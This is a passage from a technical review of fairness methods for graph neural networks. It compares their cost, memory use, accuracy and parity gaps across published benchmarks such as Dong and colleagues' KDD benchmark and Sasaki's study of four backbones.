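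These figures may exaggerate how much bias the swaps remove. If a swap replaces a neighbour in A who has a value of 0.6 with someone in B who also has about 0.6, the mix of groups changes but the average the GNN computes does not. FairSIN adds values typical of the other group, whereas Fair-ICD selects that group's least typical members. But with 266 features, even the closest match may differ a lot from the person it replaces.

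Fair-ICD uses the altered graph to train an estimator rather than to train the classifier directly. The estimator learns to predict each person's average neighbour in that graph, and Fair-ICD adds the prediction to the person's representation, much as FairSIN does. It then trains the GNN against a discriminator.

Wo and colleagues tested Fair-ICD only on Pokec-n. They report the same figures for the untreated networks and the rival methods as Yang and colleagues do, but leave FairSIN out of the comparison. Fair-ICD's ΔSP was 0.7 points with GCN, 1.4 with GIN and 1.2 with GraphSAGE, compared with 0.6, 1.1 and 1.0 for FairSIN. The two methods' accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points.

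Wo and colleagues never removed either the altered graph or the adversary, so their results do not show whether the two effects add together. An early table does not isolate the effect of altering the graph either, because its three rows repeat the GCN results of complete methods: Fair-ICD with its adversary, NIFTY and FairVGNN. The table appears to compare Fair-ICD's way of altering the graph with dropping edges and masking features.

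Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, tested such combinations more directly. They gave more weight to edges from under-represented groups, as FairSIN-G does, and combined this with either of two kinds of adversarial training. On the Pokec graphs, every combination brought both gaps close to zero, but so did most of the single methods, which left little room for improvement. On the NBA graph, one kind of adversarial training alone gave a GCN a small ΔEO but not a small ΔSP, and adding the edge weights made both small. With GraphSAGE, the other kind of adversarial training worked best with the weights. But the NBA test set has only about 78 players, so chance could easily change the methods' ranking.

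Outside graphs, *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) studied many combinations of interventions at different stages of machine learning. Combining interventions generally gave fairer results than using one, but predictive performance was lower, and adding another intervention did not always improve fairness. Some interventions also made outcomes worse for particular groups, especially the privileged one. ΔSP cannot detect this because it measures only the difference between groups.

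## Running time and memory in a benchmark of ten methods

Most of the running times so far come from papers proposing a new method. In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran ten existing methods on seven graphs, using one code library. The comparison is not fully independent, because two of the researchers also designed EDITS. The paper appeared at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2025 under the title *Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*.

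Seven of the ten methods are designed to narrow gaps between groups. The other three target individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar predictions, and are outside the scope here. Of the seven, FairGNN, NIFTY, FairVGNN, EDITS and FairEdit work with GNNs, while FairWalk and CrossWalk adjust the random walks used to compute an embedding. Dong and colleagues used a GCN in most experiments and ran each one three times.

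### The parts of cost

"Cost" covers five things, and a method can be cheap on one and expensive on another.

- The one-off edit is the time it takes to produce an altered graph. FairGNN and NIFTY have no such cost.
- The extra time per training run is the difference between training with the method and training the plain backbone. It depends on both the time per epoch and the number of epochs, which is why Zhu and colleagues report total time and time per epoch separately.
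- Peak memory is the most memory the program needs at any one moment. If it exceeds what the graphics card has, the method does not run at all.
- Tuning multiplies the other costs by the number of settings someone tries.
- Prediction time is the cost of using the finished network. FairGNN needs its adversary and estimator only in training, and NIFTY its altered copies, so both predict as fast as a plain GNN of the same design. FMP and FairProp repeat their correction at every prediction. With an edited graph, prediction is as fast as the number of edges allows, but new applicants arrive with unedited edges.

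### Which methods ran out of memory

| Graph | Nodes | Features | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 27 | None |
| Recidivism | 18,876 | 18 | None |
| Credit | 30,000 | 13 | None |
| AMiner-S | 39,424 | 5,694 | EDITS, FairEdit, FairVGNN |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 265 | EDITS, FairEdit |
| Pokec-z | 67,796 | 276 | EDITS, FairEdit |
| AMiner-L | 129,726 | 5,694 | EDITS, FairEdit, FairVGNN, FairGNN |

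NIFTY, FairWalk and CrossWalk finished on every graph. EDITS, which stores numbers for every pair of nodes, failed on every graph larger than Credit. So did FairEdit, which changes edges greedily as part of training. This contradicts *FairEdit* (2022), which describes the method as not scaling with the size of the graph, apparently meaning that its resource use does not grow.

FairVGNN's failures depend more on the number of features than on the number of nodes. It finished on both Pokec graphs but not on AMiner-S, which has fewer nodes but about 20 times as many features. FairVGNN learns which features to mask, so the large number of features probably exhausted the memory.

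FairGNN's single failure, on AMiner-L, is harder to explain. In Sasaki's tests, FairGNN trained a GCN on a Wikidata graph of 1.1 million people, using 34 GB of a 48 GB card. AMiner-L has about an eighth as many nodes, although its feature table is larger (3.0 GB against 1.8 GB). The failure may therefore come from the benchmark's code or settings rather than the method.

Whether a method can finish also depends on the graphics card. The benchmark lists an Nvidia A100 in its main text but a 48 GB A6000 in its appendix. EDITS finished on Credit and FairVGNN finished on the Pokec graphs in this benchmark, but neither could do so on the 8 GB card that Kariotakis and Konar used.

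For methods that do fit, the choice of backbone can matter more than the fairness method. Sasaki measured these peaks on the full Pokec-z graph:

| GB of memory | Plain | FairGNN | NIFTY | FairSIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| H2GCN | 15.8 | 16.6 | 18.7 | 6.4 |

FairGNN trains extra networks, so its slightly lower figure with a GCN probably reflects a smaller hidden layer. Sasaki tuned the layer's size separately for each method. NIFTY ran out of memory in some of these tests, apparently including the one with H2GCN on Wikidata. A method that never fails with a GCN may still fail with a heavier backbone.

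### How long training took

In Dong and colleagues' plots of running time on the Credit graph, every fairness method based on a GNN took longer than the plain GNN, and EDITS took the longest of the group-fairness methods. FairWalk and CrossWalk were slower than most of the GNN methods but only slightly slower than DeepWalk, the ordinary embedding method they modify. They report the same pattern on the other graphs in the appendix.

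*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* gives times in seconds, measured with a GCN on an Nvidia V100. The figures for EDITS include the edit and one training run.

| Seconds | German | Recidivism | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMP | 15.1 | 19.2 | 22.7 |
| FairGNN | 20.8 | 20.1 | 26.3 |
| NIFTY | 26.1 | 27.5 | 38.1 |
| FairVGNN | 104.3 | 99.2 | 92.4 |
| EDITS | 25.7 | 33.3 | 260.5 |

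EDITS has a competitive running time on the two smaller graphs but takes ten times as long as FairGNN on Credit. BIND, another pre-processing method, which looks for harmful training nodes to delete, takes far longer and failed to finish within 24 hours on seven of Sasaki's nine graphs.

### AUC, and what the cost bought

The benchmark's main measure of predictive performance is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of repayers approved against the share of defaulters approved as the cut-off for approval falls. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter.

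Suppose three applicants who would repay have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two who would default have 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a repayer with a defaulter. The repayer has the higher score in five of them, so AUC is 83%.

Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so AUC is still 83%, but nobody reaches a cut-off of 0.5. The lender then rejects everyone, which makes ΔSP zero. A method can therefore have a decent AUC and a tiny ΔSP while making useless decisions.

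Each cell gives AUC in percent, then ΔSP in points. A dash means that the method ran out of memory.

| | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | German | Credit | Recidivism | AMiner-S | AMiner-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GNN | 64.2 / 10.4 | 67.1 / 14.7 | 67.4 / 32.4 | 62.6 / 20.6 | 84.6 / 8.5 | 82.0 / 7.3 | 86.8 / 6.8 |
| FairGNN | 69.5 / 2.1 | 68.5 / 8.1 | 52.9 / 14.2 | 56.7 / 2.5 | 92.9 / 7.5 | 86.2 / 5.4 | – |
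| NIFTY | 62.6 / 2.5 | 66.8 / 2.4 | 62.9 / 0.3 | 61.9 / 12.5 | 85.6 / 7.9 | 79.3 / 3.3 | 86.6 / 5.9 |
| FairVGNN | 71.2 / 6.3 | 70.1 / 5.3 | 65.5 / 3.1 | 68.8 / 9.9 | 84.7 / 6.5 | – | – |
| EDITS | – | – | 60.0 / 0.2 | 61.1 / 10.7 | 92.3 / 7.4 | – | – |
| FairEdit | – | – | 56.3 / 3.2 | 62.5 / 2.0 | 82.0 / 7.4 | – | – |
| FairWalk | 64.9 / 0.6 | 61.5 / 0.3 | 54.1 / 3.4 | 55.5 / 6.2 | 72.1 / 4.7 | 65.4 / 3.1 | 88.7 / 4.3 |
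| CrossWalk | 59.0 / 1.8 | 63.0 / 0.2 | 51.4 / 0.4 | 54.5 / 6.4 | 82.9 / 5.1 | 64.4 / 3.6 | 89.7 / 5.6 |

On German, EDITS cut ΔSP from 32.4 points to 0.18, but AUC fell from 67.4% to 60.0%, and accuracy was 62.3%. About 70% of the clients are good risks, so approving everyone would give an accuracy of about 70% and a ΔSP of zero. Only FairVGNN, at 70.1%, reached that accuracy.

On Recidivism, EDITS had a higher AUC than the plain GNN (92.3% against 84.6%) and a lower ΔSP (7.36 points against 8.54). FairGNN works quite differently but had almost the same result, which points more to a poorly trained plain GNN than to an edit that makes defendants easier to classify. In Dong and colleagues' original tests of EDITS, editing this graph slightly lowered a GCN's AUC, from 86.9% to 86.0%.

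Longer running times did not reliably produce fairer results. On Credit, EDITS was the slowest of the seven methods and left a gap of 10.7 points, while FairEdit left a gap of two points with almost the same AUC as the plain GNN.

FairGNN and NIFTY both finished on six graphs. FairGNN has the higher AUC on four and the lower ΔSP on three, although on Pokec-z and Recidivism its ΔSP is lower by less than half a point. FairGNN is the riskier of the two because its AUC on German is barely better than guessing, and on Credit it loses six points of AUC while narrowing the gap by 18 points. NIFTY never loses more than 4.5 points of AUC, but on Credit it closes less than half of the gap.

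These results may not hold for other backbones. *FairEdit* compared FairGNN, NIFTY and its own method on several backbones, and their relative performance on the German and Credit datasets depended on which backbone was used. It has no results for FairGNN with APPNP because APPNP lacks the structure FairGNN requires.

### When an edit pays for itself

Let E be the time for the edit, t the time for an ordinary training run on the edited graph, and m the time for a run with a model-side method. After N runs, editing has taken E + Nt in total and the model-side method Nm. Editing is ahead once

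N > E / (m − t)

If m is no larger than t, the edit never pays for itself.

The V100 times supply m directly, and for EDITS they supply the sum E + t. There is no figure for a plain GCN, so t has to be an assumption. If it is 15 seconds, E is 245.5 seconds on Credit, and NIFTY's extra cost is 38.1 − 15 = 23.1 seconds per run. The ratio is 10.6, so EDITS takes less total time from the 11th run. The same calculation gives the following:

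| EDITS is ahead from run number | Against FairGNN | Against NIFTY | Against FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recidivism | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit | 22 | 11 | 4 |

The assumption matters most for FairGNN, which adds little time to ordinary training. EDITS's total time would fall below FairGNN's at the tenth run if ordinary training on Credit took no time, but only at the 182nd if it took 25 seconds.

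An edit can change t by adding or deleting edges. *MAPPING* (2024) presents another pre-processing method, which masks features that reveal the group, trains a small GCN to learn a weight for each existing edge, and deletes the edges with low weights. GNNs ran up to 6.43 times slower on graphs edited by EDITS than on those edited by MAPPING. FairGNN and NIFTY were 1.17 to 9.28 times slower than MAPPING's edit and a single training run combined.

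*Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* gives another set of training times on Credit: 970 seconds for a plain GNN, 980 for FairGNN, 1,030 for NIFTY and 1,021 for EDITS. The paper does not specify whether the EDITS figure includes the edit. If it does, EDITS takes less total time than NIFTY from the first run and less than FairGNN from the sixth. If it covers only training on the edited graph, each run takes 41 seconds longer than with FairGNN, so the edit never saves time over FairGNN. The times are also far longer than those on the V100, despite a newer card, so break-even points from one laboratory may not hold in another.

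### Retuning for each backbone

The saving depends on using the same edit for every model. The table gives the total minutes an organisation would need to produce five finished networks on each of four backbones, assuming every backbone takes as long as the GCN did on Credit. It shows totals first with settings known in advance and then with a search over ten settings.

| Minutes | One edit for all backbones | A new edit for each backbone | NIFTY |
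|---|---|---|---|
| Settings known | 9 | 21 | 13 |
| Ten settings tried | 46 | 179 | 38 |

With known settings, sharing one edit across backbones takes four minutes less than NIFTY, while editing again for each backbone takes eight minutes more. Separate edits save time only if the runs on each backbone alone reach the break-even number. Here that number is 11, and each backbone has five runs.

Searching for settings makes this worse, because every trial of EDITS repeats the slowest step. The 46-minute figure also depends on choosing among ten edits by EDITS's own bias measures, without training any network, and those measures predict poorly how far ΔSP will fall. A sensible compromise is to save all ten edited graphs, train each backbone on each of them and use the best one for each backbone. That takes 56 minutes, which is still longer than NIFTY but less than a third of the time that separate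 searches take.

NIFTY's 38 minutes include a separate search for settings for each backbone. Dai and Wang use different settings for GCN and GAT, which suggests that FairGNN needs a separate search for each backbone too. Model-side methods therefore have no advantage in the number of settings to try, but each trial takes less compute.

### How far to trust the rankings

Dong and colleagues rank methods by their average position on graphs without memory failures, so failing on four of the seven graphs does not lower a method's rank. They recommend EDITS, FairEdit, FairVGNN and NIFTY for a good balance of AUC and fairness, but two of these four cannot be run on a graph the size of Pokec-z.

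Methods that differ only slightly also receive different ranks. On Recidivism, the ΔSP of EDITS, FairEdit and FairGNN is 7.36, 7.39 and 7.48 points, which is too close for three runs to separate them. The benchmark reports the plain GNN in two tables, one with the group-fairness methods and one with the others, and its AUC on German is 67.4% in one and 69.7% in the other. The differences on Pokec-z and Recidivism are similar in size. The plain GNN's ΔSP varies much less, by at most 0.6 points.

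Some of the reported standard deviations are impossible if each run contributes an absolute gap. EDITS on German has an average ΔSP of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 1.78, but three non-negative numbers that average 0.18 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.31. The average may include signs, so that a gap in favour of men cancels one in favour of women. For example, gaps of +1.96, +0.18 and −1.60 would produce exactly the reported figures, although their average size is 1.25 points. FairWalk has the same problem on both Pokec graphs, and CrossWalk has it on Pokec-n. Correcting for this would still leave a large reduction on German, but it might change the order of the methods with the smallest gaps.

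A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. For the plain GNN on German it is 1.9 points, but if results follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 12. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* used ten different splits of the data and found a standard deviation of 16 points for a GCN on the same dataset.

The way settings were chosen may also bias the comparison. Dong and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest loss on the validation nodes but did not specify which loss. If that loss measures only classification error, the search favours the setting that changes the predictions least, which will often be the one with the weakest fairness correction.

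If the search minimizes each method's full training objective, the values are not comparable between settings. NIFTY's objective weights the similarity loss by λ and the classification loss by 1 − λ. A classification loss of 0.60 and a similarity loss of 0.10 therefore give a total of 0.50 at λ = 0.2 and 0.20 at λ = 0.8, so the search would select the higher λ even for an identical network. FairGNN subtracts β times the adversary's error, so a larger β also lowers the total. Too strong an adversary would be consistent with FairGNN's near-random AUC on German, though nothing in the benchmark confirms this.

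In Sasaki's tests on Credit and Recidivism, the rule for stopping training, which determines the final network, accounted for 38% of the variation in the statistical parity gap (ΔSP), compared with 55% for the fairness method and 7% for the backbone.

Comparing methods over a range of settings avoids having to pick a single setting. Dong and colleagues plot such a Pareto front only for FairGNN on Credit. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* varied the fairness settings of several methods on six datasets, where EDITS tended to narrow the gap more than FairSIN but lose more accuracy.

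## Eight configurations tested on four backbones and nine graphs

The KDD benchmark used a GCN in most of its experiments, so it is unclear whether its results hold for other backbones. Sasaki's benchmark, from October 2025, crosses eight configurations with four backbones (GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and H2GCN), three rules for ending training, and nine graphs. The configurations are the plain network, four model-side methods (FairGNN, NIFTY, FairSIN and FairGB) and three pre-processing methods (undersampling, FairDrop and BIND).

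Two of the graphs, Credit and Recidivism, link people with similar records. Four come from the Pokec social network, with a full and a reduced version for each of two regions. Sasaki made the other three, YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between people, places and other entities. These three have between 127,752 and 1.1 million nodes, but far fewer nodes have both a label and a known group (only 3,257 of 152,035 in DBpedia).

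### How BIND and FairGB work

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution*, designed BIND to find the training nodes that make a network unfair. It has three steps:

1. Train a GNN and measure its bias as the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predicted probabilities.
2. Estimate how that bias would change if each training node were missing.
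3. Delete the most harmful nodes, up to 1% or 10% of the training set, and train a new network.

Retraining the network once for every node would take far too long, so BIND estimates the effect from a single trained network. Removing node v changes the weights by roughly

(1/m) × H⁻¹ × g

where m is the number of training nodes, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and g is the gradient of the part of the loss that depends on v. That part includes v's own error and its effect on the errors of nearby training nodes. Multiplying the result by the rate at which bias changes with the weights gives the estimate. It was over 450 times faster than retraining, and its correlation with the true change was above 0.9 for sets of nodes.

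When Dong and colleagues deleted 10% of the training nodes, a GCN's ΔSP fell from 7.3 points to 1.0 on the reduced Pokec-z graph and from 6.6 to 2.5 on Pokec-n, with almost no change in accuracy. But BIND, as they define it, measures bias on the test nodes, and half of the measure they used to choose which nodes to delete depends on the test nodes' true labels, which a lender would not have in advance.

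Sasaki could not reproduce the benefit. With a GCN on the same two graphs, BIND raised ΔSP from 7.1 points to 11.0 on Pokec-z and from 7.9 to 14.8 on Pokec-n. One possible reason is that the network that picks the nodes differs from the one later trained without them. Dong and colleagues used one layer of message passing, while Sasaki's classifiers have two. BIND's edited graph can be reused, but the edit depends on what one network learned.

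Li and colleagues developed FairGB from their work on rebalancing. In every epoch, it pairs each training node with a random partner that shares either its label or its group, but not both, and adds a blend of the two to the graph. Suppose a repayer in group A has an income of 0.8, a repayer in group B has an income of 0.4, and the blend is three quarters the first. The new applicant is a repayer with an income of 0.7, and about three quarters of their contacts come from the first repayer's contacts.

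FairGB also weights the four combinations of group and label so that each has equal influence on training. Each combination's weight is the total of all gradients divided by the sum of its own, so sums of 50, 25, 15 and 10 give weights of 2, 4, 6.7 and 10.

In the original tests of FairGB with GraphSAGE, ΔSP fell from 28.2 points to 2.2 on German and from 3.8 to 0.8 on Recidivism. On Credit it fell from 15.9 to 1.6, although a second table in the same paper gives 3.3 for the full method. Sasaki's results with a GCN are much worse. FairGB left ΔSP unchanged on Credit and raised it from 8.3 points to 10.3 on Recidivism. On the reduced Pokec-z graph, it lowered ΔSP from 7.1 points to 5.3, but accuracy fell from 68.6% to 57.0%. The size of the training set may explain part of the difference on Recidivism, because artificial examples help most when real ones are scarce. Li and colleagues trained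 on only 100 labelled nodes, while Sasaki trained on 60% of the labelled nodes.

### Three rules for stopping

A network's accuracy and fairness change from epoch to epoch, so researchers usually keep the version that scores best on a separate set of validation nodes. Sasaki compared three scores: accuracy, F1, and a mixed score,

accuracy + F1 − ½ (ΔSP + ΔEO)

Suppose a network has an accuracy of 70%, an F1 of 72% and gaps of 12 and 10 points after 40 epochs, and an accuracy of 69%, an F1 of 71% and gaps of 4 points each after 60 epochs. The mixed scores are 131 and 136, so the mixed rule keeps the later version, while the other two rules keep the earlier one. The mixed rule takes almost no extra computation, but it requires knowing the group of every validation node.

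Sasaki used Shapley values to divide the variation in results among the method, the backbone and the stopping rule. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the explained variation across every order in which the three factors can be introduced. The backbone accounts for 0.9% to 6.5% of the variation in ΔSP, depending on the type of graph, and the stopping rule for 15% to 47%. On the knowledge graphs, the stopping rule matters almost as much as the fairness method. On Credit and Recidivism, however, the backbone accounts for 39% of the variation in ΔEO.

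The backbone's share can be small even when the methods transfer poorly. Suppose one method narrows the gap by five points with GCN and widens it by five with GAT, while another does the opposite. Neither method transfers, but the average gap is the same for both backbones, so the backbone would seem not to matter.

### Changing the backbone

Sasaki's sensitivity tables address transfer more directly. For each method, they give the standard deviation of the relative change in a result, apparently in percent, when the backbone or the stopping rule changes. These are the figures for ΔSP:

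| | Social graphs, new backbone | Social graphs, new rule | Knowledge graphs, new backbone | Knowledge graphs, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27 | 57 | 2,281 | 1,283 |
| FairGNN | 26 | 67 | 2,685 | 5,924 |
| NIFTY | 22 | 40 | 171 | 184 |
| FairSIN | 31 | 80 | 186 | 788 |
| FairGB | 215 | 168 | – | – |
| Undersampling | 54 | 99 | 1,311 | 3,741 |
| FairDrop | 66 | 97 | 84 | 349 |

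FairDrop's results seem to vary least across backbones on the knowledge graphs, but on the social graphs they vary about three times as much as NIFTY's. Undersampling and FairDrop both edit the data, yet on the social graphs their results vary more than those of FairGNN, NIFTY and FairSIN. This suggests that editing the data does not make results independent of the backbone.

The very large percentages for the knowledge graphs come mostly from dividing by small numbers. On Wikidata, FairGNN's ΔSP is 0.22 points with a GCN chosen for accuracy and 1.15 with H2GCN and the mixed rule, an increase of 423% but less than one point. On YAGO, the same switch lowers FairGNN's ΔSP from 18.8 points to 10.4, which is a far more important change but only 45%. The measure is also lopsided, because a gap can grow by thousands of percent but cannot shrink by more than 100%. A low percentage can therefore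 represent a large change, as with FairDrop, whose gap shrinks by 79% to 97% on all three knowledge graphs after the same switch.

A more useful test of transfer is whether a method improves on the plain network with each backbone. The table uses Sasaki's full results for GCN with the accuracy rule and H2GCN with the mixed rule to compare each method with a plain network under the same backbone and rule. The last column counts the graphs where the method narrowed ΔSP in both settings.

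| | GCN: smaller ΔSP | GCN: higher accuracy | H2GCN: smaller ΔSP | H2GCN: higher accuracy | Smaller ΔSP with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 3 |
| NIFTY | 1 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| FairSIN | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 2 |
| FairGB | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | – | – | – |
| Undersampling | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 5 |
| FairDrop | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 |
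| BIND | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 |

Undersampling was the most consistent. It narrowed the gap with H2GCN on all five graphs where it narrowed it with GCN. FairDrop narrowed the gap on six graphs with each backbone, but only four graphs were common to both. Some of these improvements are tiny, such as 0.05 points for FairDrop with GCN on Pokec-n, so the counts are only a rough measure.

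FairGB has no results with H2GCN because the two are incompatible. The likely reason is that H2GCN relies on separate tables of direct and more distant neighbours, while FairGB adds new nodes and edges in every epoch. Li and colleagues had concluded that FairGB generalises well to different networks after testing it on GraphSAGE, GCN and GIN, none of which needs such tables.

### Accuracy and parity on the knowledge graphs

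Sasaki also calculated the correlation between accuracy and the gaps across methods, backbones and stopping rules. A correlation near 1 means that more accurate networks tended to have larger gaps. The table lists these correlations with the difference in base rates, calculated from Sasaki's node counts. It omits Recidivism, which has a correlation of 0.11, because its counts were not available in the same form.

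| Graph | Correlation of accuracy and ΔSP | Difference in base rates (points) | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label (%) | Plain GCN: accuracy / ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.23 | 5.6 | 77.9 | 78.2 / 3.8 |
| Pokec-n, reduced | 0.38 | 3.3 | 55.5 | 66.5 / 7.9 |
| Pokec-z, reduced | 0.30 | 3.2 | 50.3 | 68.6 / 7.1 |
| Pokec-n, full | −0.33 | 1.5 | 71.6 | 89.1 / 2.6 |
| Pokec-z, full | 0.05 | 6.6 | 70.8 | 90.1 / 6.3 |
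| YAGO | 0.88 | 2.1 | 51.9 | 69.9 / 24.4 |
| DBpedia | 0.84 | 12.5 | 61.1 | 54.9 / 10.0 |
| Wikidata | 0.67 | 55.7 | 66.8 | 67.1 / 2.0 |

Accuracy and parity conflict much more on the knowledge graphs than elsewhere. On the full Pokec-n graph, the more accurate networks tended to have smaller parity gaps. Sasaki's headline correlation between AUC and ΔSP on Wikidata is 0.87, but the benchmark seems to have swapped AUC and F1.

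The F1 and AUC labels are also swapped in the main results. If a network's accuracy is a, its F1 cannot exceed 2a/(1 + a). For the plain GCN on the full Pokec-n graph, that limit is 94.3%, but the value in the row labelled F1 is 94.7%. The value in the row labelled AUC is 81.0%, which is a plausible F1. On Credit, the "AUC" of 87.5% is almost exactly the F1 of a classifier that assigns everyone the most common label. The F1 figures below therefore come from the rows labelled AUC. The correlation of 0.87 may also be for F1, but the correlations with accuracy are unaffected.

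On Wikidata, the conflict is partly due to base rates, since a much larger share of the labelled men than of the labelled women are politicians. A perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 56 points, so a network that gets better at recognising politicians will tend to have a larger gap. Zhao and Gordon's bound is still far from binding. Women are only 18% of the labelled people, so a classifier that predicted equal shares of men and women to be politicians could be almost 90% accurate, and no network in Sasaki's full Wikidata results exceeds 73%.

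Base rates cannot explain the gaps on YAGO, where they are 47% and 49%. A perfect classifier would have a gap of two points, but the plain GCN has a gap of 24 points and a ΔEO of 33. These gaps come from the network's errors. About 97% of YAGO's edges join members of the same group, so message passing may give the two groups quite different representations. Some of the correlation may also come from networks that learned very little, because these have both low accuracy and small gaps.

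### Comparing small gaps with the commonest label

On both Wikidata and Credit, a majority-class predictor would be only 0.3 points less accurate than the plain GCN. Accuracy and F1 together reveal how close each network comes to giving everyone the same label. The share of nodes that receive a positive prediction is

(1 − accuracy)/(1 − F1) − share of nodes whose true label is positive

For the plain GCN on Wikidata, this is 0.329/0.199 − 0.668, or about 98%. The table shows the formula's result for each method with a GCN and the accuracy rule, assuming the test nodes have the same mix of labels as the whole graph.

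| | Credit: accuracy | Credit: positive predictions | Credit: ΔSP | Wikidata: accuracy | Wikidata: positive predictions | Wikidata: ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-class predictor | 77.9 | 100% | 0 | 66.8 | 100% | 0 |
| FairDrop | 78.0 | 99.5% | 1.4 | 66.7 | 97.4% | 2.0 |
| Undersampling | 78.1 | 97.7% | 2.2 | 72.2 | 85.7% | 19.5 |
| Plain network | 78.2 | 96.9% | 3.8 | 67.1 | 98.3% | 2.0 |
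| FairGNN | 78.3 | 96.8% | 4.0 | 66.5 | 99.5% | 0.2 |
| FairGB | 78.2 | 95.8% | 3.9 | – | – | – |
| FairSIN | 78.6 | 95.3% | 4.9 | 73.0 | 85.7% | 21.1 |
| NIFTY | 78.4 | 94.9% | 4.7 | 67.8 | 95.2% | 5.4 |

On both graphs, ΔSP closely tracks the number of people who get a negative prediction. FairDrop has the smallest ΔSP on Credit and FairGNN the smallest on Wikidata because each gives almost everyone the same prediction. Undersampling raises ΔSP on Wikidata from 2 points to 19.5 because the network, which had learned almost nothing without it, can now tell some politicians from other people. Accuracy also rises by five points, even though undersampling removes the difference in base rates from the training data.

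Results on DBpedia were worse. Every configuration that finished with either GCN and the accuracy rule or H2GCN and the mixed rule was less accurate than always predicting the most common label, which gives 61.1%. FairDrop had a gap of 0.5 points with H2GCN, but its accuracy was only 53.6%, so the small gap has little value.

In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) independently found the same problem and recommend checking the false positive rate, the share of truly negative nodes that receive a positive prediction. The lender described earlier approved 14 of the 100 applicants who would default, so its false positive rate was 14%. On Credit, Ye and colleagues measured close to 100% for FairSIN. Sasaki's figures imply about 88% for FairSIN with a GCN, 92% for the plain network and 99% for FairDrop.

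Ye and colleagues propose reweighting edges to make message passing more balanced, and report false positive rates 39% lower than those of existing fair GNNs. They also present a theorem that this reweighting limits the false positive rate of any classifier, but it cannot be right as stated, because a classifier that approves everybody has a false positive rate of 100% on any graph.

The mixed stopping rule makes the problem worse, because a majority-class predictor can score well on it. On Wikidata, such a predictor would score 66.8 + 80.1 = 146.9, while FairSIN with a GCN, the most accurate configuration there, would score only 138.0 after the deduction for its gaps. With H2GCN and the mixed rule, four of the five configurations that finished on Wikidata ended within a point of the majority-class accuracy of 66.8%, with gaps below two points. A stopping rule that uses fairness therefore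 also needs a minimum accuracy above the majority-class level.

### Time, memory and tuning

BIND finished within Sasaki's 24-hour limit only on the two reduced Pokec graphs. Its running time grows at worst with the square of the number of training nodes. Dong and colleagues used at most 500 training nodes from each class, or 1,000 in all, while a 60% training split of Credit has 18,000 and could take up to 324 times as long. The number of training nodes cannot fully explain the results, because BIND finished on the reduced Pokec-z graph with about 4,600 and failed on DBpedia with about 2,000. DBpedia has 20 times as many nodes in total, so the size of the whole graph probably matters too.

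Sasaki attributes FairSIN's long running time to its changes to the graph. H2GCN, the backbone that needs more memory, also took much longer than the others with every method. FairGB used the most memory relative to graph size, 19.8 GB on Credit compared with 1.5 GB for the plain network, and it ran out of memory on all five of the larger graphs.

The number of settings to try differs even more. Multiplying the options in Sasaki's search gives these totals for each graph, backbone and stopping rule:

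| Method | Possible combinations of settings |
|---|---|
| FairGNN | 844,800 |
| NIFTY | 640,000 |
| FairSIN | 103,680 |
| FairDrop | 1,536 |
| Undersampling | 1,152 |
| FairGB | 40 |

Trying every combination of settings for FairGNN would take almost ten days at one second per training run, so a practical search can cover only a small part of the range. The same number of trials would cover a much larger share of FairDrop's options. Sasaki did not run a search for BIND and instead used the settings from the original paper to save time.

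### Whether the stage of intervention predicts the result

Sasaki concludes that pre-processing often improves fairness, while model-side methods improve accuracy. Four of the methods fit this pattern well. NIFTY and FairSIN raised accuracy on most graphs but rarely narrowed the fairness gap, while undersampling and FairDrop narrowed the gap on most graphs but rarely raised accuracy. But FairGNN, a model-side method, performed like the pre-processing methods, and Sasaki ranks it with them. BIND widened the gap in three of its four tests in the full results, and FairGB usually improved neither accuracy nor fairness with a GCN.

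Some of the apparent advantage of pre-processing also comes from networks that make nearly constant predictions. Deleting edges or training nodes gives a network less to learn from, which can push it towards predicting the most common label and so reduce ΔSP. The results on the reduced Pokec graphs are more convincing because accuracy there is well above the majority-class level. On Pokec-n, undersampling cut a GCN's ΔSP from 7.9 points to 3.7 with no loss of accuracy. On Pokec-z, FairGNN cut the GCN's ΔSP from 7.1 points to 3.0 and lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, while undersampling cut ΔSP to 1.8 and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

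## Fair classifiers that ignore the graph

Most of the experiments so far use the same few graphs, and three of these (German, Credit and Recidivism) began as tables with no links between people. If the edges in these three graphs add little to what a network could learn from the features, tests on them cannot show whether it is better to edit the graph or change the network. One way to check how much the edges add is to run classifiers that ignore them.

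### How the tables became graphs

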